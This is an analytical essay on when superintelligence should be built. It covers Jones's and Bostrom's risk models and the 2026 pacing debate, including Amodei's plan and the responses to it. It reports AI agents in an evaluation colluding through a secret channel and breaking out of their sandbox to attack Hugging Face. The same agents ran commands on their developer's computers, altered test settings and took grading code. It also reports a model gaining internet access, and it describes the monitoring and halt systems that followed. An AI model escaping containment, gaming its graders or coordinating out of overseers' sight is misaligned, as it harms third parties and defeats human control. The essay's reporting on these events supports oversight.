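The economist Charles Jones asked how much risk people should accept in exchange for wealth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent for every year people use it, but carries a fixed yearly chance of killing everyone. They should continue as long as

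yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. In the United States, it is about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000, which gives a value of roughly 6. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, the cost is 6 percent of consumption and the gain is 10 percent, so people should use the AI. At 2 percent, the cost is 12 percent and they should never start.

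They should also stop once they are rich enough, because the value of life rises with wealth. In the 1 percent case, they reach that point when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. How soon this happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value. If γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ = 2, wellbeing has an upper limit however rich people become, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent total risk of extinction.

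In a second version, people face the whole risk once, when they switch the AI on. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth taking:

| γ | 10% yearly growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

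Jones finds the top row unappealing and notes that economists usually assume γ is above 1. If they are right, even infinite wealth alone justifies very little risk. Longer lives justify much more risk because they offset the risk of death directly. The economic argument is therefore fairly weak, and most of the case against delay depends on cures.

In Jones's model, people must choose now or never whether to build the AI, which makes refusing look worse than it is. Those who refuse give up the lower death rate forever, although in reality they could build the AI later. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety work lowers the risk. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added pauses and safety progress to the model, and a correction in August 2025 found that some pauses were worthwhile after all.

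### Bostrom's patient

In the 2026 paper, Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because someone who declines to play is safe, whereas everyone alive today will die of something even if no one builds superintelligence.

The first calculation ignores waiting. People alive today can expect about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, only about 0.07 percent would die each year, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching it immediately therefore increases life expectancy if

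(1 − risk of killing everyone) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97 percent. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, it would fall to 33 percent.

The second calculation assumes that safety research cuts the remaining risk by a constant percentage each year while people go on dying of other causes. With a starting risk of 20 percent, a 10 percent yearly cut justifies waiting about eight months before launch, and a 50 percent cut justifies waiting 2.6 years. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the same cuts justify waits of 9.4 and 3.9 years. If it starts at 1 percent, neither rate justifies waiting.

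Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. With a 20 percent risk and a 10 percent cut, valuing each future year 3 percent less than the one before extends the wait from eight months to 2.6 years. Making life after superintelligence twice as good removes the wait. Also assuming that people value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth brings it back to just over a year. These waits are all short, but an assumption Bostrom keeps through most of the paper makes them shorter than they should be.

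### When another year stops paying

Suppose that 1 percent of the people now alive die each year, that launching today carries a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, and that safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. As in Bostrom's model, a successful launch gives each survivor 1,400 years. Another year of waiting is worthwhile if

fall in risk > death rate × chance of a successful launch − 1/1,400

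The left side is what the year gains. On the right, the people who die during the year lose their chance of a very long life, but only if the launch would have succeeded. The last term is a small credit for the ordinary year that everyone else lives through. In percentage points, the gain and the cost are:

| Year of waiting | Risk at the start and end | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20.0%, 18.0% | 2.00 | 0.75 |
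| 5th | 13.1%, 11.8% | 1.31 | 0.81 |
| 9th | 8.6%, 7.7% | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 10th | 7.7%, 7.0% | 0.77 | 0.86 |

The ninth year barely pays and the tenth does not. Bostrom's formula gives the exact moment:

best wait = (1/r) × ln[p(m + r) / (m − n)]

where p is the starting risk, m the death rate before launch, n the death rate after it (1/1,400) and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. A yearly cut of a tenth means r = 0.105, and the answer is 8.6 years.

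Bostrom assumes the same starting risk and the same safety progress but gets eight months, entirely because he sets the annual death rate at 2.5 percent. He chose that rate because a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year gives people 40 more years on average. But 62 million deaths a year in a population of about eight billion is less than 0.8 percent. Most people die in old age, so a constant rate that gets the average remaining lifespan right predicts far too many deaths in the next few years, which are the years that matter for a short delay. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so 1 percent is a rough figure for the coming decade.

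Changing the speed of safety progress gives these results:

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Best wait at a 1% death rate | Best wait at Bostrom's 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 5% | 5.4 years | None |
| 10% | 8.6 years | 8 months |
| 25% | 6.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |

The longest waits are worthwhile when safety work is moderately effective. If it achieves little, people die during the delay for almost no reduction in risk, and if it works very well, a short wait is enough. Nobody knows which row is realistic, though Dario Amodei's claim that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk would fit one near the bottom.

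The next table shows the effect of counting future people too, again with a 1 percent death rate and a 10 percent yearly cut. In the second and third rows, "equal" means that all future lives together are worth as much as the long lives that people now alive could gain. Those rows also assume that future people lose nothing from delay. The last two rows count only whether humanity survives, as in *Astronomical Waste*, and assume a future of a billion years.

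| Whose lives count | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 8.6 years | 8% |
| Future people, with equal total weight | 15.5 years | 4% |
| Future people, with ten times the weight | 34 years | 0.6% |
| Survival only, with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 29 years | 0.9% |
| Survival only, with no other risk of extinction | 160 years | Almost none |

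The fourth row assumes that a successful superintelligence would remove the other dangers, so each year of waiting leaves humanity exposed to them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's point about stagnation matters most here. If those dangers carry a risk of one in a thousand a year, the best wait falls from 160 years to 29. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder 2021) uses a similar trade-off and finds that taking a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity as a whole.

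The longer figures are not forecasts, because no safety programme would keep cutting the risk by a tenth for a century. But they show why two people who accept the same facts about AI can disagree by decades about how long to wait. Even someone who cares only about people now alive could reasonably want to wait several years.

### Building quickly and pausing at the end

Bostrom expects safety research to progress very fast for a few months once AGI exists, then more slowly. Before that, researchers can only study weaker systems. Afterwards, they can examine the finished system directly and use it to help with the work.

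In one scenario, AGI is five years away and safety work cuts the risk by 5 percent a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about four months, 25 percent for the next year, and 5 percent or less after that. If the risk starts at 20 percent, people should wait about nine months between building AGI and releasing it widely. If they could also choose when to build it, they should be what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", building it immediately and then pausing for 1.3 years.

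This is a version of the surgical pause that Scott Alexander described in 2023, and it has the same weakness. Bostrom assumes the fast early progress and has no measurements to support it. The plan also assumes that the danger comes mainly from releasing the system, but in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out during an evaluation, before any release. If researchers cannot contain a system while they study it, the months when Bostrom expects most of the safety progress are also dangerous, and reaching them sooner leaves less time to learn how to contain it.

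Bostrom does not claim that the models justify a particular policy, and lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. Several are ones Belrose feared in 2023. Others include the risk that a pause that comes too early might leave people unwilling to stop again when it matters, and that an exemption for national security might move AI research into the military. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its own lead to work on safety, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But with leads as short as today's, such a pause would probably be too short even by Bostrom's calculations.

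### Cures without superintelligence

The patient in Bostrom's analogy has only one possible treatment. People who want to ban superintelligence but keep other AI reply that narrower systems could find many of the cures.

If they are right, fewer people die during the wait. In the example above, halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent extends the best wait from 8.6 years to almost 16. Bostrom accepts the principle and says that effective anti-ageing treatments could justify a much longer delay, even before they arrived, if people expected them soon. But he doubts that weaker AI would cut deaths quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. The faster drug approval that Walter wants would save lives with or without superintelligence.

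The same practical problem makes superintelligence less valuable, at least at first. Even if a machine designs a perfect drug in a day, the drug still has to be tested for safety in people and manufactured. Bostrom's model applies the low death rate to everyone from the moment of launch. If superintelligence only raised average life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the best wait with Bostrom's death rate and a 10 percent yearly cut would be about 11 years instead of eight months, because people who died during the wait would lose less.

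The reply about narrow systems works less well when the proposed slowdown is broad. A cap on all large training runs could delay medical models along with dangerous ones, and general models may prove best at medical research. Anyone who relies on this reply has to favour restrictions that exempt medical AI and be able to distinguish it from other AI.

### Benefits postponed and losses that last

Another reply is that a delay only postpones the benefits, while extinction destroys them. This is true for humanity and for everyone who lives through the delay, but someone who dies of cancer in the meantime never gets the benefits. The reply therefore works well if future people count, but only partly otherwise.

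In comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic objected that, on the person-affecting view, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on any slim hope of immortality. The critic added that people care whether humanity continues after them, even if they care more about their families. Another commenter replied that ordinary people show little concern for distant generations in their spending and politics. Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view isn't his overall position, but he thinks it deserves some weight alongside others. If so, the lower rows of the table of weights are closer to a complete answer than the top row, and the paper's short waits are closer to a minimum than a recommendation.

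Jones also points out that the calculations treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, since nobody would be left to recover. Counting it as worse makes longer waits worthwhile.

Launching a dangerous superintelligence is also irreversible, while a decision to wait can be revisited, which makes waiting more valuable when researchers expect to learn something. Bostrom models this with safety tests that more dangerous systems are more likely to fail. In the scenario where AGI is five years away and the system's danger is unknown, the tests extend the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. They help because the people in charge can launch early if the results are good and later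 if they are bad. As Bostrom stresses, the tests have this value only if those people act on the results, so somebody has to be able to see whether they do.

The option to change course is also useful only if a delay can end. Bostrom worries that a decision-maker could find a reason to wait each time the launch date arrives, so a treaty's exit conditions matter.

### Consent

A heart patient chooses whether to have the operation, but hardly anyone has been asked about superintelligence, and a failed launch would kill people who had refused. The researcher Jan Kulveit objected in the comments that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's wishes and puts a planner in charge. Bostrom replied that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a decision whoever makes it, and that the real process is unlikely to be fully legitimate anyway. His reply defends doing the analysis, but it doesn't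 entitle a company to act on the results.

People would also choose different launch dates. Under the assumptions of the worked example, a very ill person with a 6 percent chance of dying in the next year gains from a launch as long as the risk from launching is no more than about 36 percent. A healthy person with a 0.5 percent chance of dying does better to wait until that risk is below 4 percent. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off favours launching sooner.

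People's actual wishes may not follow this pattern. Häggström, aged 58, finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances in *full speed ahead*, a reply to Bostrom. Most American adults in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll wanted superintelligence to wait, though the question didn't mention lives lost in the meantime. Delay also affects people who have not agreed to it, including patients who would gladly take the risk. But patients can accept or refuse a risky treatment for themselves, while nobody can accept the risk of superintelligence without imposing it on everyone else.

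## June to September 2026: AI company staff and chief executives ask for a slower pace

In the summer of 2026, many of the people who build frontier models began to ask for slower development. In early June, Anthropic called for slowing or suspending development, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. In late July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might need to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up. By mid-September, the heads of four rival companies had publicly agreed that progress should slow. Two developments did much to change their minds: AI systems were doing more and more AI research, and a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company.

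### AI systems that do AI research

In June Amodei wrote that AI now produced most of the code at the biggest AI companies, although four years earlier models could barely write a sensible line. But writing code is only part of research, which also involves choosing experiments, running them and interpreting the results.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents' success rate was 79 percent at monitoring training runs but 25 percent at writing code that serves models.

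Success at tasks does not translate directly into faster progress, because people still have to do the rest. If AI did a share *a* of the work instantly and people did the remainder at their old speed, research would go 1/(1 − a) times as fast:

| Share of the work AI does | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 23% | 1.3 times |
| 46% | 1.9 times |
| 79% | 4.8 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

The formula overstates the gain because it leaves out the time people spend checking failed work and waiting for chips. But it helps explain why staff could be alarmed while the gains were still modest. Most of the acceleration comes near the end, when AI takes over the tasks it used to be worst at. Going from 23 to 46 percent makes research less than one and a half times as fast as before, while going from 79 to 95 percent makes it more than four times as fast.

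It is hard to tell how near that end is. In November, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempt. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. OpenAI's figures point the same way, but they measure how often agents finish a task, not how fast models improve.

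### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a test of hacking skill. Each was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment, and a separate program was supposed to grade it. METR's investigation, published in August, found that the agents had instead been communicating through the secret message board. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, more than to steal the answers. In an account that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November, OpenAI added that on 19 July five agents had built on others' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, and that they had changed the test's settings and retrieved private grading code.

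Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The most natural explanation is the old problem that training rewards a measurable stand-in for what developers want. An agent that has learned to pursue a high score has a reason to target whatever produces the score. The scale of the agents' cooperation was new. Amodei describes a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success.

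The damage was small, and no one was hurt. Amodei thinks this was only because the agents were not capable enough to do worse. He thinks an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might, within 6 to 12 months, take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The July attack is good evidence for the misalignment. The rest of the forecast assumes that developers will not fix the fault by then and that defenders will not improve as fast as attackers. The attack provides little evidence for either assumption.

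Amodei also warned against treating the attack as one company's failure, since Anthropic and others had had similar but less severe incidents. If the fault comes from training methods that every frontier company uses, better practice at OpenAI alone won't be enough, and all the companies need time to find better methods.

### The staff statement

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared in July and gathered 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, several of Anthropic's founders, and senior people at Google, so by 2026 a person could evidently voice concern about the pace of AI development and keep a senior job. *A Right to Warn*, two years earlier, had 13 signatories, nearly half of them anonymous. akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the new list on 28 July, in which 267 of 1,134 signatories, just under a quarter,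 were anonymous.

The signatories ask the US government to back an international effort to create "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated. They say that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world has no way to slow everyone down together. They conclude that people may need "the option to buy time".

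The statement calls for the means to slow AI development but not for a slowdown yet, so a company could endorse all of it and still start its next training run on schedule.

Preparing early to slow AI development can be worthwhile because the preparations take time. Suppose governments need 18 months to develop ways to check compliance with a limit on AI research, and a clear warning comes 12 months before a dangerous model. A government that starts work at the warning finishes six months too late, while one that started a year before the warning finishes six months before the danger. Even Walter, the oncologist, could sign, because if the danger never appears, a government that prepared early has wasted some money on inspection methods but has not delayed any medicines.

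The signatories differed in what they wanted. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would provide much-needed time and that survival depended on coordinating to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote more cautiously that the statement would help establish common knowledge about a possible need for coordination, and that companies should start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Common knowledge means that everybody knows something and knows that the others know it too. It matters most where each side would hold back if it expected its rival to do the same, as in the "trust" world that Roussel and colleagues modelled.

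The statement does not specify who would decide to slow down, or on what evidence. It also depends on the US government, and tools that no government is willing to use would provide no extra time.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In early September, Jacob Coxon left the AI industry after three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He had worked first at OpenAI and then, in 2026, at Anthropic, which he had thought more cautious. On 8 September he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

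*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of this at more than one in ten over the next decade. His estimate covers a longer period than Coxon's, so it is less alarming than the comparison may suggest. The 2023 survey of researchers showed that such estimates are not unusual in the field. They reflect what insiders believe and may be too high or too low.

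Coxon's career is more informative about the choice of remedy. His complaint was partly about conduct, but he had already moved to the company he thought more careful and decided that the difference was too small.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. This went further than his June essay. There he had defended the disclosure laws of 2025 as right for their time, because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, and a detailed law might have missed them. He thought the evidence now justified compulsory outside testing for four dangers:

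- hacking
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated research that could speed up the other three.

The government could block a model that failed the test, but a company whose models kept passing could release them as fast as it liked. By September, Amodei no longer thought such tests were enough.

He does not regret that there was no pause in 2023. A pause "made little sense", he writes, because there was no good use for the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Nora Belrose made much the same argument against the pause at the time. It is a reasonable argument about experiments, but some useful work did not need a stronger model. Governments could have spent those years working out how to register chips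 and inspect data centres, the kind of tools that Amodei and more than a thousand others found missing in 2026.

He thinks the answer is different now because today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, which makes them an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes companies could greatly reduce the risk if they had even another year or two to work on alignment before models reached critical levels of capability. The public would also get time to decide how people should use the technology.

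This is a judgment about the speed of safety research, which nobody has measured. The experiment in which AI agents reduced ten known faults gives it some support, but only for faults that researchers can already test for. If he is right, and safety work halves the remaining risk every year, a risk of 20 percent falls to 5 percent in two years. By the earlier calculation, which counted only people now alive and assumed that 1 percent of them die each year, the best wait would then be almost four years. So if his optimism about safety research is correct, it would justify a longer delay than he asks for.

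Amodei rejects a halt because people would lose the benefits of AI. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable 50 years ago. He also expects authoritarian states to build powerful AI if democracies don't. Under pacing, as he defines it, companies could continue training but would have to take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

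"Adequate" could mean almost anything, so a binding rule would need a number. At the growth rates used earlier for the two-year cap, effective compute rises about 25-fold a year. At half that pace, it would rise fivefold a year and take two years to rise 25-fold. Progress would still seem fast to most customers, as Amodei says it should under pacing. But a company that had just found a much better training method would have to leave some of its chips out of the next run, and nobody outside would know about the method unless the company told them.

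### Three steps, starting with openness

Amodei's plan has three steps, which he says need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and called on governments to require it of its competitors.
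2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, so far as they can verify compliance.

The first step is a transparency measure and does not slow AI development. A company could give evaluators desks in every office and still release a stronger model each month. Ines, the editor who wanted openness at today's speed, could support this step without accepting the other two.

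Evaluator access comes first because the later limits would be hard to check without it. Checking a limit on the use of AI in AI research, for example, requires details that only insiders see, such as which model the researchers are using. An evaluator has a fair chance of finding these out by reading the logs and talking to staff, but almost none by examining only a finished model. Access during training and testing would also cover the stage at which the July attack happened, before any release.

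Published reports are a poor substitute for embedded evaluators. Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes in his essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, called this the essay's most revealing line. Embedded evaluators could notice an omission, but their contract would determine whether they could tell the public about it.

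The second step could conflict with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. A promise by several companies to improve their products more slowly looks like an agreement to give customers less. Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Within days, four consumers quoted both men in a lawsuit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had already agreed to slow AI (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. A limit set by Congress would avoid most of this trouble, because the companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal.

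### A slowdown no longer than the lead

Amodei argues that American companies should slow down only by an amount "limited by the lead" they have over Chinese projects. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes and attacks this passage. If American companies slowed down more than that, Amodei argues, Chinese developers would pull ahead and run the alignment risks that the American companies were preventing. Even if Chinese developers avoided those risks, he adds, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

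This ceiling is hard to reconcile with his hope of gaining a year or two, because the public lead is about 3 months. In the earlier example, an independent follower was 12 months from a dangerous level of capability and the leader was 9 months away, so the leader had 3 months to spare.

Amodei wants to lengthen the lead. He wants the United States to refuse to sell China advanced chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling, remote access to foreign data centres and unauthorised distillation. He also wants AI companies to improve their security. If these measures halved the follower's speed, the follower would need 24 months and the leader would have 15 months to spare. Moonshot reportedly fears a slowdown of roughly that size from losing foreign data centres. The plan can produce the time Amodei wants only if the restrictions slow the follower by about that much, and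 most of the extra time would come from slowing China.

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, quoted three researchers who thought Amodei wanted both cooperation and containment. One of them, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Restrictions that provide more time for the second step may thus make the third harder. A supporter can reply that China might refuse to cooperate anyway, leaving the restrictions as the only source of extra time, and that a longer lead would give Washington more to bargain with. The ministry's reaction does not show which view is right, since a government privately interested in a deal might complain just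 as loudly.

Shultz objects that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. Shultz also argues that American companies are plainly not "carefully preventing" that loss of control. The second objection is well founded, given the July attack and the low grades for existential safety in the Future of Life Institute's index.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what a lead consists of, since a country can have the best model and still have fewer of the factories, robots or trained engineers that drones require. Bauschard also warns that an overwhelming American advantage might make Beijing think it is running out of time and tempt it to act first, perhaps against Taiwan. Bauschard's third criticism, that Amodei fears AI in general will escape control but assumes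 China's AI will obey, is weaker. The passage from Amodei covers both the case in which Chinese developers lose control and the case in which they keep it.

### Rivals agree and Trump refuses

Altman replied the same day in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026): "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". He promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Trent reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed.

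Only Altman's reply contained a commitment, and it concerned the step that would not slow development. A company gives up little by agreeing that everyone should slow down until someone proposes a figure for how much. Even so, the replies weaken the old excuse that no competitor would consider slowing down.

President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that there could be guardrails, but said "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that would not happen. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that on 14 September he called the whole premise a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

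Trump's concern about the lead has some merit. Three months is a short lead, and outsiders cannot see either side's unreleased models, so a government could use up the lead without knowing it. But Amodei's plan limits the slowdown to the size of the lead, so it would give the lead away only if someone measured the lead wrongly. Winning is also worth much less if the winner cannot control the AI it has built.

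The refusal mattered because the later steps need government action. Companies could adopt embedded evaluators without anyone's permission, but only Congress can pass an antitrust exemption, and only governments can make a treaty.

### Whether embedded evaluators would stay independent

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, gave the most substantial criticism of the plan. Amodei cites a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that those supervisors are there because the government requires them, and that banks cooperate because the government can impose huge fines. An evaluator who is there by invitation has no government mandate and no threat of fines to secure cooperation.

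Karpf argues that pay makes this worse, having seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn similar salaries, he expects the money to come from people deeply invested in Anthropic, and if they earn a fifth as much for the same skills, he expects them to eventually apply for a job there. He thinks the likely result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm whose audits failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

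Amodei's partial answer is that governments should make embedded evaluators compulsory. Under his June proposal, governments would either test models directly or authorise and inspect the private organisations that do. That would supply the legal force Karpf says is missing. A public agency could also collect a levy from AI companies and use it to pay the evaluators' salaries. METR showed some independence in October, when it called an Anthropic risk report "far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment with confidence. But none of this protects the voluntary version. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when competition made it harder to keep, and it could end an evaluator's access for the same reason. Karpf's objection is therefore a strong argument for putting the first step into law, but a weaker one for going without it until then, because outsiders would see less.

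Karpf also complains that every part of the plan suits Anthropic. He accepts that Amodei means what he writes, but says that Anthropic is ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". Trent goes further, saying that the company uses existential risk as marketing and pacing as a way to keep competitors out.

How far pacing would protect Anthropic depends on the rule. If every company had to improve at half its previous speed, the ranking would stay the same, which would benefit the leader. If the limit applied only to the most capable models, followers could keep their normal speed and catch up, as in the worry about China. Critics can't easily argue that the same limit would both shut competitors out and let them overtake. Expensive compliance rules are a more plausible barrier to competition, since a large company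 can afford them and a small one may not. Altman and Musk, who were behind Anthropic by Karpf's account, agreed anyway, though they too might benefit from rules that kept newcomers out. Anthropic's possible self-interest is a good reason to have somebody else write the limit, but it doesn't show that a limit would be a mistake.

### Slower for the sake of going faster

In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Venkatesh Rao (2026) argues that accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, need not oppose a slower pace. He adapts a well-known saying: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI."

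An example with invented numbers shows when this could be true. Over two years, a company at full speed makes 24 months of progress, or 18 if an accident leads to a six-month shutdown. A company that slows by 5 percent and avoids the accident makes 22.8 months of progress. The slower company makes more progress on average if the faster one's chance of a shutdown is above 20 percent. With a 20 percent slowdown, that chance would have to be above 80 percent.

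An accelerationist can therefore easily accept a little pacing, especially after an attack that led lawmakers to call for a slowdown. Much more pacing would be worthwhile only if the likely shutdown was very long. The argument also covers only the progress lost to an accident, not the harm to everyone else. Amodei's botnet would mostly harm people who don't work in AI, so the best speed for an accelerationist is probably faster than the best speed for the public.

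### The case for stopping first

Others thought the plan far too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's response to Amodei's follow-up essay of November. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks American companies should resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

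The disagreement is mostly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei hopes that a year or two will bring great gains in safety. Lifland doubts that researchers, even with help from AI systems, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, and expects the work to take many years. The American lead is shorter than that, so on this view a deal with China is necessary, whereas Amodei lists it as the last and hardest of three steps.

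Amodei's best reply is that slowing to half speed would leave more time for the talks than stopping. By the earlier arithmetic, a complete stop would use up a three-month lead in three to six months, while half speed would make it last twice as long. A stop would send a stronger signal, but the United States might then have to restart in a hurry, with no lead left to allow for caution. The reply is much weaker if Lifland is right that the work will take years, because then neither three months nor twelve would be enough without China.

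Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. This is a conditional pause with no stated trigger, and Anthropic itself would judge whether the condition had been met.

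## August to December 2026: what companies and governments did

OpenAI had already stopped some of its training when Amodei published his September essay, and it stopped more eight days later. In the following months Anthropic put off training its next model, the US government collected promises from six companies, and California sued OpenAI. Only a few of these actions slowed AI development. Most of the others were attempts to make it safer or easier to check.

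| Action | Kind | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses in August and September | Slowing, for about 25 days in all | Only OpenAI |
| OpenAI's new monitoring, halt system and reviews | Safer practice | Only OpenAI |
| Anthropic's late start on its next model | Slowing, by at least six weeks | Only Anthropic |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps build the next | Slowing | Only Anthropic |
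| Evaluators inside Anthropic, and METR's review of its risk report | Transparency | Only Anthropic |
| White House accord | Mostly safer practice | Nobody |
| US–China incident hotline | Transparency between governments | Nobody |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Safer practice and honest disclosure | The courts |

### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August, in response to the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Sam Altman described "various degrees of misalignment" in OpenAI's unreleased models. The company was also rewriting its safety rules, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

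Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a new rule for stopping a training run or a test. Automatic monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run immediately. This is a conditional pause with a clear trigger, which most companies' published frameworks lack. But it stops one run at a time, so it does little to slow the company.

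The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. A research model had gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it dealt with the problem. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company described what it had changed:

- Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them.
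- A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- Staff write safety cases, and a model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release.

The reviews are probably the most useful change, because they cover the period before release, when the July attack happened and when current laws are weakest. The August rule allows up to an hour between detection and the order to halt, so the 35-second switch saves almost no time unless people also decide faster.

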